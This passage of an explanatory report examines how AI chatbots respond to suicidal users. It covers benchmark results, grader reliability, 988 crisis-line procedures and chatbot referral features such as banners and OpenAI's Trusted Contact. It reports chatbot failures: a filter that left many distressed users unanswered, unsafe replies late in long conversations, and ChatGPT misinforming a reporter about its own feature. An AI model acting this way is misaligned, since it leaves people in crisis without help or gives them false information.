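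It is also unclear how often a chatbot should invite someone to keep talking to it. Judd and colleagues point to evidence that asking about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, and they worry that people feel rejected when a chatbot withdraws. VERA-MH, however, penalises chatbots that encourage users to rely on AI instead of people. A reply could address both concerns by asking a question about the danger and using the answer to help the person reach someone.

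In the DistressBench tests, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of its attempts, apparently because a filter had blocked the response. The filter left 34% of conversations with escalating distress unanswered, but only 0.8% of those about suicide planning, where the danger was most direct.

Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model, and people using the Claude app may never encounter it. The filter also distorted the comparison between versions. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall, but mostly because it replied more often. In conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%.

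### What the developers report

AI companies run their own tests, often on conversations that outsiders can't see. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version released that August. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

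Newer figures come from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports published with its models. In August 2026, OpenAI reported self-harm scores of 93.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the same table, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 84.4% in its original version, 87.5% after an update in May and 93.7% after another in June. Most of the gain therefore came from updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, and the newer models scored about the same as its June version. OpenAI warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable, so the difference between 91% and 93.4% does not reliably measure progress.

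These benchmark scores may also be narrower than they appear. In the 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explains that LLM graders check whether a reply contains anything its policies forbid. If the 2026 scores were graded the same way, a reply could pass without asking a question or naming a crisis line. The scores would then be closer to the "contains nothing harmful" row of DistressBench, where the median is 94.5%, than to the rows where models score poorly.

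In late 2025, Anthropic described three kinds of test for Claude. The first used single messages. The second used longer simulated conversations to check whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. The third had Claude continue real conversations that an older model had sometimes handled badly.

| Appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
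|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversations | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The three models did almost equally well on single messages, but in longer conversations Opus 4.1 failed about three times as often as Opus 4.5. A company that published only the single-message results would have left out this difference. The single-message test was still useful for checking whether the models were too cautious. Claude refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research.

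In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded worse than earlier models in some ways to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed these problems by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. This is a quick fix, similar to what Goel and colleagues did with their clinicians' instructions. But companies that build their own products on Claude write their own system prompts, so they would not get the fix automatically. Anthropic said it was working on the problem in the training of future models.

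In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled questions of user wellbeing about as well as Opus 4.8, although its answers were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm. Anthropic reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 on its general safety tests. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

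### How far to trust the scores

All of these scores depend on someone deciding what a good reply is, and clinicians often disagree about that. In OpenAI's review, two clinicians rating a reply as desirable or undesirable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were desirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.42 to 0.54.

Detailed checklists improve agreement. Using one, Bentley and colleagues' clinicians reached 0.77 on a similar scale. Some of the remaining disagreements were extreme. The most common was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm" for the same behaviour in the same conversation.

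Clinicians agree more when they use a checklist partly because its questions are easier to answer. In DistressBench, they agreed well on whether a reply contained the right resources (kappa 0.77). But when Rein and colleagues asked them whether they would send the reply to the user, agreement was barely above chance (kappa about 0.05). Replies that a clinician would send met 67% of the criteria on average, and replies the same clinician would not send met 58%. Higher scores were thus only weakly associated with a better overall impression.

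LLM judges add errors of their own, though these are less of a problem than one might expect. The DistressBench judges agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another (kappas of 0.73 and 0.64). The judges' verdicts were decided by a majority of three, which smooths out individual quirks, so the higher agreement doesn't show that their judgment is better than the clinicians'. When Rein and colleagues repeated the grading with three different judges, the order of the models hardly changed, but the median score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, but they are still approximate, since fewer than half of the gaps between neighbouring models were statistically significant.

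LLM judges are less reliable at catching individual dangerous replies. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the four judges caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviours that most clinicians had rated as potentially harmful. One judge, GPT-4o, was too lenient about as often as it was too harsh, so its errors roughly cancelled out in the average, but any harmful reply it missed could still hurt the person who received it.

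Checklists also favor longer replies, which have more chances to mention what the clinician wanted. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words per reply, more than twice as many as the typical model, and it fell from first place to seventh when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length. They think the adjustment goes too far, because a crisis number and a safety plan take up space. But 747 words is a lot to read in acute distress, and chatbots lose points on VERA-MH for giving resources in an overwhelming way, so Muse Spark's replies could score worse on that test.

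The simulated users are another weakness. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study gave the way the users communicated a median realism rating of 3 out of 5. When the clinicians disagreed with the intended level of suicide risk, they nearly always rated it lower, so the users may have seemed less desperate than intended. DistressBench users send only three messages, whereas Kalinich and colleagues saw detection get worse over 200 turns. Simulations can also be too demanding, since Transluce made many of its users unusually difficult.

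Commercial interests are hard to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own tests, decide what counts as success and choose what to publish. Spring Health employed the clinicians who validated its test. Meta, whose models took the top three places in DistressBench, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. Rein and colleagues checked whether the Meta model among their judges favoured Meta's chatbots, and found that it didn't. They are also releasing half the conversations, so outsiders will be able to repeat that part of the test.

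No study has yet shown that people do better after talking to a chatbot that scores higher on these tests. Rein and colleagues did not measure real-world harm, and Goel and colleagues say their results don't establish whether a reply would lead someone to seek help. OpenAI's October 2025 report comes closest to everyday use. Using recent ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often than before. The estimate doesn't cover what users did after reading those replies.

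## How crisis lines judge danger and hand callers over

Most chatbots that recognise a crisis refer the user to a crisis line, so the value of the referral depends on what happens when the person calls. Like detection software, crisis lines have to judge danger from a conversation with a stranger, but their counsellors can ask direct questions, stay on the line and, if necessary, send help to the caller's home.

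The main US crisis line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres that answer calls, texts and web chats. It replaced a ten-digit number in July 2022, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) counts more than 23 million contacts since then. Volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). But in a survey of adults under 50, far more people named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of mental health support, according to Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*.

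Suppose a woman calls 988 late one evening, two weeks after losing her job. She has been thinking about killing herself.

### Getting through

She first hears a menu with options for veterans, Spanish speakers and LGBTQ+ young people. (The federal government ended the LGBTQ+ service in July 2025, but it was running again by October 2026, according to Gebbia (2026), *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support*.) If she chooses the general service, the system sends her call to a centre in her area, where counsellors are more likely to know the local clinics and crisis teams. If nobody answers within two minutes, the call goes to a national backup centre. For texts and chats, the limit is five minutes.

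GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a federal audit, gives the monthly figures from July 2022 to September 2025:

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Share answered | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100% | 70% to 99% |

Almost all unanswered calls are abandoned, meaning the line disconnected before a counsellor picked up. The network received 460,264 calls in September 2025, so roughly 46,000 were abandoned that month. Some callers changed their minds and some lost their signal, and the figures don't show how many were in danger. The share of calls answered that month ranged from 57% to 100% across states.

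Texts and chats are slower partly because the conversations last longer and some states don't staff them around the clock. The worst delays came in the summer of 2024, when the number of texts and chats jumped.

Crisis Text Line, a separate US nonprofit that people reach by text, handles busy periods by using a machine-learning model to move people whose first messages suggest the highest risk to the front of the queue. For example, if 20 people are waiting and counsellors start one conversation a minute, the last person to join waits 20 minutes when people are answered in order of arrival. If that person is the only one in acute danger, and the model flags them and four others wrongly, they wait at most five minutes.

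Only one flag in five is correct in this example, but a false alarm just makes other people wait a few minutes longer. A missed case also does less harm than it would in a chatbot, because the person still reaches a counsellor if they keep waiting.

### Asking about suicide

988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide in every conversation, even if the person never mentions it. 988 Lifeline's companion guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, sets out two questions: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Counsellors can use their own words, but the guide recommends asking within about the first five minutes of a call, or the first five to seven messages of a text conversation, in case an attempt is already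 under way.

Asking about the past few days makes it easier for people to start talking. Someone who isn't ready to discuss tonight may be able to say that last weekend was bad.

Crisis lines haven't always asked callers about suicidal thoughts. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviews a study in which researchers listened in on 1,431 calls to a US network in 2003 and 2004. The helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls, and about one call in six fell below minimum standards, for example because the helper showed no empathy or respect. In a Californian study ten years later, counsellors at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other hotlines.

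The chatbots that Bentley and colleagues tested also failed to ask clearly in more than half of the clinicians' ratings. Humans seem to have improved after networks trained them to ask and checked that they did, which is some reason to think chatbots can improve too.

If the woman says that she has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor has to explore four areas:

| Area | What the counsellor wants to know | What the woman might say |
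|---|---|---|
| Desire | Does she want to die, and why? | She feels like a burden on her family |
| Intent | Does she mean to act, and has she planned or prepared? | She has no plan and doesn't mean to do anything tonight |
| Capability | Could she act on it, given her past and her situation? | She attempted suicide once, years ago |
| Buffers | What is keeping her alive, and who could help? | Her sister lives nearby, and she has an interview on Monday |

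Crisis lines usually judge a person to be at imminent risk if the person wants to die, intends to act on it and is able to. This woman wants to die and may be able to kill herself, but she denies any present intent, so she would probably not meet these criteria. She would meet them if she said that she meant to act tonight and had everything she needed.

### How reliable the judgment is

Counsellors can disagree about the same caller. The network's definition of imminent risk leaves a lot to personal judgment, as Drapeau (2024) admits in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a white paper from Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network. The definition doesn't specify how soon the danger has to be, and nobody has tested whether desire, intent and capability predict what callers do over the next few hours or days. In a 2007 sample from four centres, one sent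 emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Some of that gap may reflect different callers, but its size suggests that the centres were also applying different standards.

In *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, researchers tried to follow 2,000 young people whom a Chinese hotline had rated as high-risk, and reached 1,656 at least once. Of those, 278 (16.8%) carried out a suicidal act within a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers followed callers for only about five months on average, and the callers they couldn't reach were more likely to have reported strong intent.

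So a high-risk rating from this hotline identified a group in serious danger, although the study didn't follow lower-risk callers for comparison.

### What 988 does about imminent risk

If the counsellor decides that the woman is at imminent risk, the 988 policy sets out what to try, in this order:

1. The counsellor works with her to make her safer. She might agree to call her sister while the counsellor stays on the line.
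2. The counsellor looks for the least invasive step that would keep her safe, taking her wishes into account. If her sister can stay overnight, nobody else may need to come. The counsellor has to consider every available alternative before asking for emergency services.
3. The counsellor sends emergency services without her consent only if she remains unwilling or unable to protect herself, or if an attempt is already under way.

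The third step is a last resort, but once a case meets those conditions, the counsellor must request help whether or not the caller agrees. Supervisors have to be available at all hours to advise on these decisions. They review each dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours, to see whether something less invasive could have worked.

The duty exists because crisis lines used to do too little. The researchers who listened in on calls in 2003 and 2004 recorded 33 suicide attempts in progress. According to Drapeau, helpers sent emergency services in only six of these cases and took no rescue action in ten. These findings led the network to write guidelines for callers at imminent risk. In a 2012 study of eight centres, emergency services went out in 77% of attempts in progress.

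In that study, counsellors handled 491 calls that they judged to involve imminent risk. In 39% of them, they reduced the risk enough during the call that no rescue was necessary. Emergency services went out with the caller's cooperation in 19% of the calls and without it in 25%. In most of the others, the counsellor took another step, such as having someone drive the caller to hospital.

### How often emergency services go out

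Across all calls, dispatches are rare. Drapeau added up reports from two groups of centres, mostly covering October 2019 to September 2023:

| | Local centres | National backup centres |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Emergency services sent | 38,759 (2.0% of calls) | 19,457 (1.7% of calls) |
| With the caller's agreement | 16,779 (43% of dispatches) | 10,125 (52%) |
| Without it | 16,402 (42%) | 7,281 (37%) |
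| Person not found, consent unclear | 5,578 (14%) | 2,051 (11%) |

Fewer than one call in 100 therefore led to a recorded involuntary dispatch, but around four in ten dispatches were involuntary. People who want to reassure callers tend to quote the first figure, while critics quote the second. If nobody in the "not found" row had agreed to the dispatch, the involuntary share would rise to 57% at the local centres and 48% at the backup centres.

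The numbers have serious gaps. Local centres chose whether to report, and the number reporting fell from 92 to 20 over the period. Much of the data comes from before the 988 number existed, and the table covers only calls. Centres also recorded imminent risk and dispatches separately, so it isn't clear how many dispatches were for callers they judged at imminent risk.

A dispatch is much more likely when someone calls about another person. In a study of 172 such calls involving imminent risk, emergency services became involved in 58%. The counsellor often can't question the person in danger, which makes it harder to find out whether the danger has passed or to agree on a less forceful response than a dispatch. The 988 guide therefore recommends bringing the person at risk into a three-way conversation where possible. Counsellors would face the same problem if a company reported a user's messages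 to a crisis line.

### Finding the caller and choosing whom to send

Counsellors can't see exactly where a caller is. Since September 2024 the network has routed calls to centres by the phone's approximate location, but it still routes texts by area code and chats by the zip code a person types in. Someone who moved from Ohio to Oregon and kept their number would reach a counsellor in Ohio by text. GAO reports that the network plans to start using approximate location for texts by April 2027.

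None of this gives the counsellor an address. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* explains that the counsellor can ask for one and, in rare cases, can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to locate the phone. CLASP (2024), an anti-poverty group that campaigns against forced treatment, notes that the policies also require counsellors to share names, contact details and addresses with the authorities when they can't reduce an imminent risk. Even so, responders couldn't find the person in about one in seven of the local centres' dispatches. These can be missed cases even though the counsellor recognised the danger and acted on it.

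"Emergency services" can mean police, firefighters or an ambulance crew, and CBS News points out that the data don't show how many involuntary dispatches involved police. A mobile crisis team, by contrast, is made up of mental health workers who come to the person, try to calm the crisis and arrange further care. Crisis centres have to find out which teams operate nearby and make formal agreements with them where they can.

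The distinction between a mobile crisis response and an emergency dispatch can be unclear. Under 988's definitions, a mobile response can include a "co-responder" team, which usually pairs a clinician with a police officer, so a caller could meet an officer without the visit counting as an emergency dispatch. Counsellors can also send a mobile team without the person's consent.

Where mobile teams exist, they seem to handle most of the cases they attend. NRI (2025), a research group that works with state mental health agencies, reports that in one state crisis centres resolved 78 of every 100 contacts themselves. Mobile teams went out for 21 and resolved 72% of those without more intensive care, leaving about six contacts in every 100 that needed it, such as a stay in a crisis unit. The state had a full set of crisis services, so its figures show what is possible rather than what a typical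 caller can expect.

### Safety plans and follow-up

The woman who called about her job probably needs none of this. Once the conversation is calmer, she and the counsellor write a safety plan together. It covers her warning signs, ways of coping, people to call, professionals who can help and how to make her surroundings safer. The counsellor tailors it to what she has said, so it would include her sister. At the end, the counsellor can offer a follow-up call.

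Federal researchers interviewed 437 adults who had used 988, two thirds of whom had made a safety plan with a counsellor. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that those who had made a plan were more likely to say that the contact helped and stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The plans may have helped, but people who were already calmer and more willing to talk may also have been more likely to finish one.

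Counsellors in *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri* liked safety planning, but one said that going through all of it would take "an ideal call". Many callers are too upset, tired or short of time to finish, so they may leave with only part of a plan.

### Warm handoffs and cold referrals

A counsellor who thinks a caller needs treatment can give them a clinic's number, which is called a cold referral. In a warm handoff, the counsellor calls the clinic with the caller on the line, or stays in contact until someone there takes over.

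Many callers don't follow up on cold referrals. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises a telephone study of 376 US callers, in which only 44% of those whom counsellors had referred to mental health care went on to use it. Callers with health insurance and those already in treatment were more likely to go. Those who didn't go cited barriers including cost, a shortage of services and their own doubts about treatment. A warm handoff could help with some of these barriers, but it wouldn't cover the cost of treatment.

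That makes warm handoffs sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect. None of the nine telephone studies in Spahn and colleagues' review compared a warm handoff with a cold referral. The closest evidence comes from three groups of people.

Veterans have the most complete handover arrangement. Counsellors on the Veterans Crisis Line can refer a caller to a suicide prevention coordinator in the veterans' own health system. In a study of 646 calls from one week in 2010, 84% ended with the problem resolved or with a referral to a local provider, but this figure doesn't measure how many veterans then received care. Most other callers have no single health system that can take over their care.

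The evidence on callers to the national line is about follow-up calls. Researchers interviewed 550 suicidal callers who had received them, and 79% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. These reports should be taken seriously, but the study had no comparison group, and people who disliked the service were probably less likely to agree to an interview.

Randomised trials have tested follow-up mainly in patients leaving hospital, with less encouraging results. *Suicide Prevention and Follow-Up Services* describes a French trial with 605 patients, some of whom received phone calls one month and three months after discharge. Over 13 months, the patients who were called had about as many repeat attempts as those who received the usual care. Trials of follow-up postcards had mixed results. Because these trials tested later contact, they provide little evidence about warm handoffs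 during a crisis, in which a counsellor stays on the line until a clinic picks up.

988 requires one kind of warm handoff. A centre that requests emergency services must confirm that they reached the person, and try again if they didn't. Doing less would be hard to defend, even without evidence from a trial.

### Do crisis lines help?

Callers usually sound better at the end of a call than at the start. Spahn and colleagues found that distress or suicidal thoughts fell in studies from the United States, Belgium, Taiwan and Lebanon, the largest of which had 63,696 callers. Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed an Australian study of 100 recorded calls to a children's helpline. Independent raters heard a clear drop in suicidal thinking, though 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end.

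Before-and-after studies like these can't show how much of the improvement the call caused, since many callers would probably have improved anyway, like the veterans flagged by REACH VET. A caller who fears a visit from the police also has a reason to say they feel better.

In the best trial, researchers randomly decided when centres in the national network would receive a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, then listened to 1,507 calls. Callers who spoke to a counsellor who had taken the course had 74% higher odds of seeming less suicidal by the end than callers who spoke to other counsellors. So the way a counsellor handles a call matters, though the trial couldn't show what would have happened without a call.

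In the survey of 437 people who had used 988, 98% found it helpful and 88% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. These figures are very high for a health service, and they almost certainly overstate how well 988 works, because people who had a bad experience are harder to recruit and people who died could not be surveyed. Hoffberg and colleagues rated 80% of the studies in their review at high risk of bias, and noted that many had left out the callers in most danger.

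The strongest evidence on deaths came out in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. Vishal Patel and colleagues used death records going back to 1999 to estimate how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide after July 2022 if 988 had not launched. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports 35,529 deaths by the end of 2024, which is 4,372 (11%) fewer than the 39,901 expected.

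Comparing deaths with a forecast like that attributes every change after July 2022 to 988, so the comparisons between states, age groups and countries matter more than the total. Suicides were 18.2% below the forecast in the ten states where 988 use grew most and 10.6% below it in the ten where use grew least. *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) also reports that the drop was smaller among people over 65, who use the line less, and that England, which had no comparable new line, saw no similar change.

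These findings are consistent with 988 saving lives. But deaths fell substantially even where use grew least, which suggests that something else also contributed. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American that states with high uptake may also be investing more in suicide prevention generally. Their other programmes could explain part of the larger drop in those states.

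Later figures are another reason for caution. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) found that suicides across all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025, while contacts with 988 kept growing. This shows that other causes can outweigh any effect of 988, but it doesn't refute the *JAMA* result, which covers younger people and an earlier period. On this evidence, 988 has probably prevented some deaths among young people, and the estimate of 4,372 is more likely to be too high than too low.

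### Lines that ask for consent

If the woman had called Samaritans, the best-known helpline in the UK, the conversation might have been similar, but the last step would have been different. Samaritans normally calls an ambulance only if the caller agrees. Exceptions include callers who can no longer make decisions for themselves, and children or vulnerable adults in danger. But if a capable adult refuses an ambulance, the volunteer is expected to keep listening.

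Trans Lifeline, a US peer-support line run by trans people, also refuses to send emergency services without consent. Its *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions because crisis care should be safe, open about its practices and based on consent. Saltz and Leibowicz report related concerns from people with experience of suicidal crises, including the danger of police visits for some minority groups and the fear of being hospitalized against their will.

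Some critics doubt that 988's promise to intervene only as a last resort means much. The network dropped the term "active rescue" when it revised its policy in December 2022. But Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, that "in a functional way, it is not that different".

In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. These fears are far more common than involuntary dispatches, which are recorded on fewer than 1% of calls. But the dispatch figures don't show how many people stay silent out of fear, and counsellors can't help with thoughts that callers hide.

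The hardest case for a consent-only policy is an attempt already in progress. Drapeau told CBS News that someone injured during a call needs a response, and that he doubted involuntary interventions could disappear completely. The Samaritans exception for people who can't decide for themselves covers some of these callers, such as those who lose consciousness. The two policies differ most over callers who are lucid and in immediate danger but refuse help.

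Outcome data can't settle that disagreement yet. In an online survey of 1,309 people who had contacted Samaritans, respondents said they felt less suicidal, lonely and afraid afterwards, much as 988 callers do. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether asking for consent leads more people to seek help, or how many callers' deaths an ambulance might have prevented.

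## How AI services connect users to people

A crisis-line counsellor can make a "warm handoff", for example by ringing a clinic while the caller is still on the line. Chatbots can't yet do anything comparable. In March 2026, AI companies, clinicians and people who had lived through suicidal crises met at a workshop. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants called the warm handoff a largely unsolved design problem. Chatbots instead use simpler routes, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the user.

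| Route | What triggers it | Who checks first | What anyone else learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline named in a reply | The chatbot's own reading of the conversation | Nobody | Nothing |
| Banner or one-tap call | Usually a separate classifier | Nobody | Nothing, unless the user makes contact |
| Suggestion to contact a friend | The chatbot's own reading, or a flag | Nobody | Whatever the user decides to say |
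| Alert to a chosen adult (ChatGPT) | An automated flag for a serious safety concern | Trained reviewers | That suicide came up in a worrying way |
| Alert to a parent (ChatGPT) | An automated flag on a linked teenager's account | Trained reviewers | That there may be a serious self-harm concern |
| Call to emergency services | No major AI company is known to do this for self-harm | | |

Companies show a phone number or banner automatically, without human review, because a false alarm does little harm when nothing happens unless the user acts on it. An alert reaches another person whatever the user does, so OpenAI has humans check it first.

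### Helpline numbers and banners

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK, and the online directory Find A Helpline elsewhere. Users may not realise that a 988 counsellor can send emergency services without their consent, whereas a Samaritans volunteer normally wouldn't.

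This route fails if the model doesn't use it. OpenAI acknowledged in the same article that ChatGPT might name a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a detection system separate from Claude triggers the company's banner, so the banner doesn't depend on the wording of Claude's reply. The services shown depend on the user's location and come from ThroughLine, which maintains the Find A Helpline directory. Anthropic sends the helplines nothing about the user or the conversation, and ignoring the banner doesn't affect the user's account.

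Once the banner has appeared, it doesn't appear again for about two hours. This spares a novelist from seeing it after every paragraph, but someone might dismiss it after a vague remark and disclose a suicide plan forty minutes later. Only Claude's own reply could then offer a helpline. Anthropic could show the banner again when the danger rises, but it would need a detector that rates severity well.

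Anthropic also links to a safety-planning tool from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. The tool takes about five minutes, requires no account and works in nine languages. Anthropic suggests using it while waiting for a helpline to answer, which is sensible because replies to texts can be slow. But people who write a plan alone have no counsellor to ask them about what they have left out.

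ThroughLine's directory also serves Pi, a companion chatbot from Inflection AI. Sharing a directory saves each company from keeping its own list of helpline numbers for every country, though an outdated entry could mislead users of several chatbots.

Banners can also fail to appear. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, Moen (2026) reports a published test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal ideation. The test was small and Moen's summary comes from an app maker's website, so this evidence shows only that a chatbot with a crisis banner may not always display it. Anthropic describes its detection system as part of its own consumer app, so users of other companies' products built on Claude may not have one.

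### Google, Meta, xAI and companion apps

Other companies' written policies differ a lot. According to Saltz and Leibowicz's February 2026 comparison, Google's policy for Gemini is to redirect the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when it flags a message as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. But in an example they collected that month, Gemini gave a long answer to a message about self-injury, with coping techniques and services to contact. A company's policy may therefore not reliably predict what its users see.

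Meta publishes Llama Guard, a classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, but developers who build on Meta's Llama models choose whether to block replies, show a banner or do neither. xAI's policy forbids Grok from facilitating harm to the user's own life, and Grok shares crisis resources, though reportedly not consistently. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy from the Chinese company DeepSeek on how its chatbot should respond to suicidal users.

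Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025) commits its companion app, Pi, to acknowledging the user's distress and giving local crisis resources. Pi may also pause the conversation to give the user a break. A pause might lead some people to call for help. But Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* points out that some users don't want a human referral and would rather talk to the AI. A pause could end the only conversation these users were willing to have.

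### Suggesting a friend

A chatbot can also encourage users to contact someone they know. Saltz and Leibowicz compare this to Question, Persuade, Refer, a method the public can learn for helping a suicidal person. The helper asks about suicide, persuades the person to accept help and refers them to it. Someone Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested that chatbots could play the helper's role.

A chatbot is better suited than a banner to persuading a user to contact someone, because it can ask whom the user trusts and help write a first message. But the user may not want to send it. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, says that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. She isn't sure that a bot can help them overcome that belief.

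### Trusted Contact, step by step

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026. The feature can send a message even if the user can't bring themselves to send one. If the divorced man who wanted help with a thank-you letter to his brother had had this feature, it might have sent a message for him.

The man would have to add a trusted contact himself in ChatGPT's settings. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, each personal account can have one contact, who must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea) and has a week to accept. Accounts run by workplaces and universities don't have the feature. The man may well not name his brother, because he thinks his brother is worn out from checking on him.

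If he does, and his brother accepts, automated monitoring looks for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern. The thank-you letter alone would probably not trigger a flag. Suppose he then writes that he plans to kill himself at the weekend, and the system flags the conversation.

Suppose a user has listed his brother as a contact. OpenAI promises that before any human reviews the conversation or any alert goes out, ChatGPT will tell the user that OpenAI may notify his brother. ChatGPT also suggests ways he could start the conversation with his brother himself. He could then call his brother, or presumably remove him as a contact, since users can do that at any time. The warning is fair to the user, but it could also lead him to be vaguer with ChatGPT next time.

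Trained reviewers then read the conversation and decide whether the concern is serious. Unlike crisis counsellors, they can't ask the user what he meant. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, whereas 988 answers the average call in under forty seconds. An hour is far too slow for someone who acts within minutes, though it may be fast enough for someone who plans to act days later.

OpenAI hasn't said how often it meets the target. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read, though this may not be the team that handles Trusted Contact. A rough calculation shows how many reviewers Trusted Contact might need. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If 0.15% of them show signs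 of suicidal planning or intent, that is about 1.35 million people a week. If only 1% of those had a trusted contact, and the system flagged each of them once, reviewers would receive about 80 cases an hour. At ten minutes a case, OpenAI would need 13 or 14 reviewers on duty at all times, and more to deal with false alarms.

If the reviewers share the concern, the user's contact gets a message by email, text, WhatsApp or ChatGPT. OpenAI's sample message names the user and says he discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It encourages the contact to reach out, warns that the system may have misread the situation, and suggests calling emergency services or a helpline if the contact fears for the user's immediate safety. The user must provide an email address for the contact, but a phone number is optional, and an email sent overnight may go unread for hours.

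The message includes none of the conversation. This protects the man's privacy, but it also leaves his brother unaware of the weekend, which the reviewers know about. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the brother to ask directly about suicide, to try another way of reaching the man if he doesn't answer, and to call emergency services if he believes the danger is immediate.

OpenAI doesn't call the police, but its message may lead a worried relative to call them with very little information. If the brother calls 988 instead, the counsellor may be unable to question the man, which makes a dispatch more likely.

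OpenAI describes no step in which anyone checks that the brother read the message or reached the man. A 988 centre must make a similar check after sending emergency services. OpenAI tells users that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service and that they shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Finding the feature

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature must be set up in advance, so it can help only people who know about it. When NPR checked in September 2026 how users would learn of it, the reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a message about it. A colleague then opened a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention the feature either. When asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT first replied that the user might be thinking of another app, and confirmed that the feature existed only after the reporter corrected it.

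OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when someone types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. NPR's test involved only a few people but found a clear gap in the sign-up process. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered Trusted Contact before any emergency.

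There seems to be demand for letting users choose a contact in advance. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They wanted to make this choice while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the setup simple but thought it might be harder to follow when very upset. Her participants already belonged to peer support groups, so people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be less interested.

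### Alerts to parents

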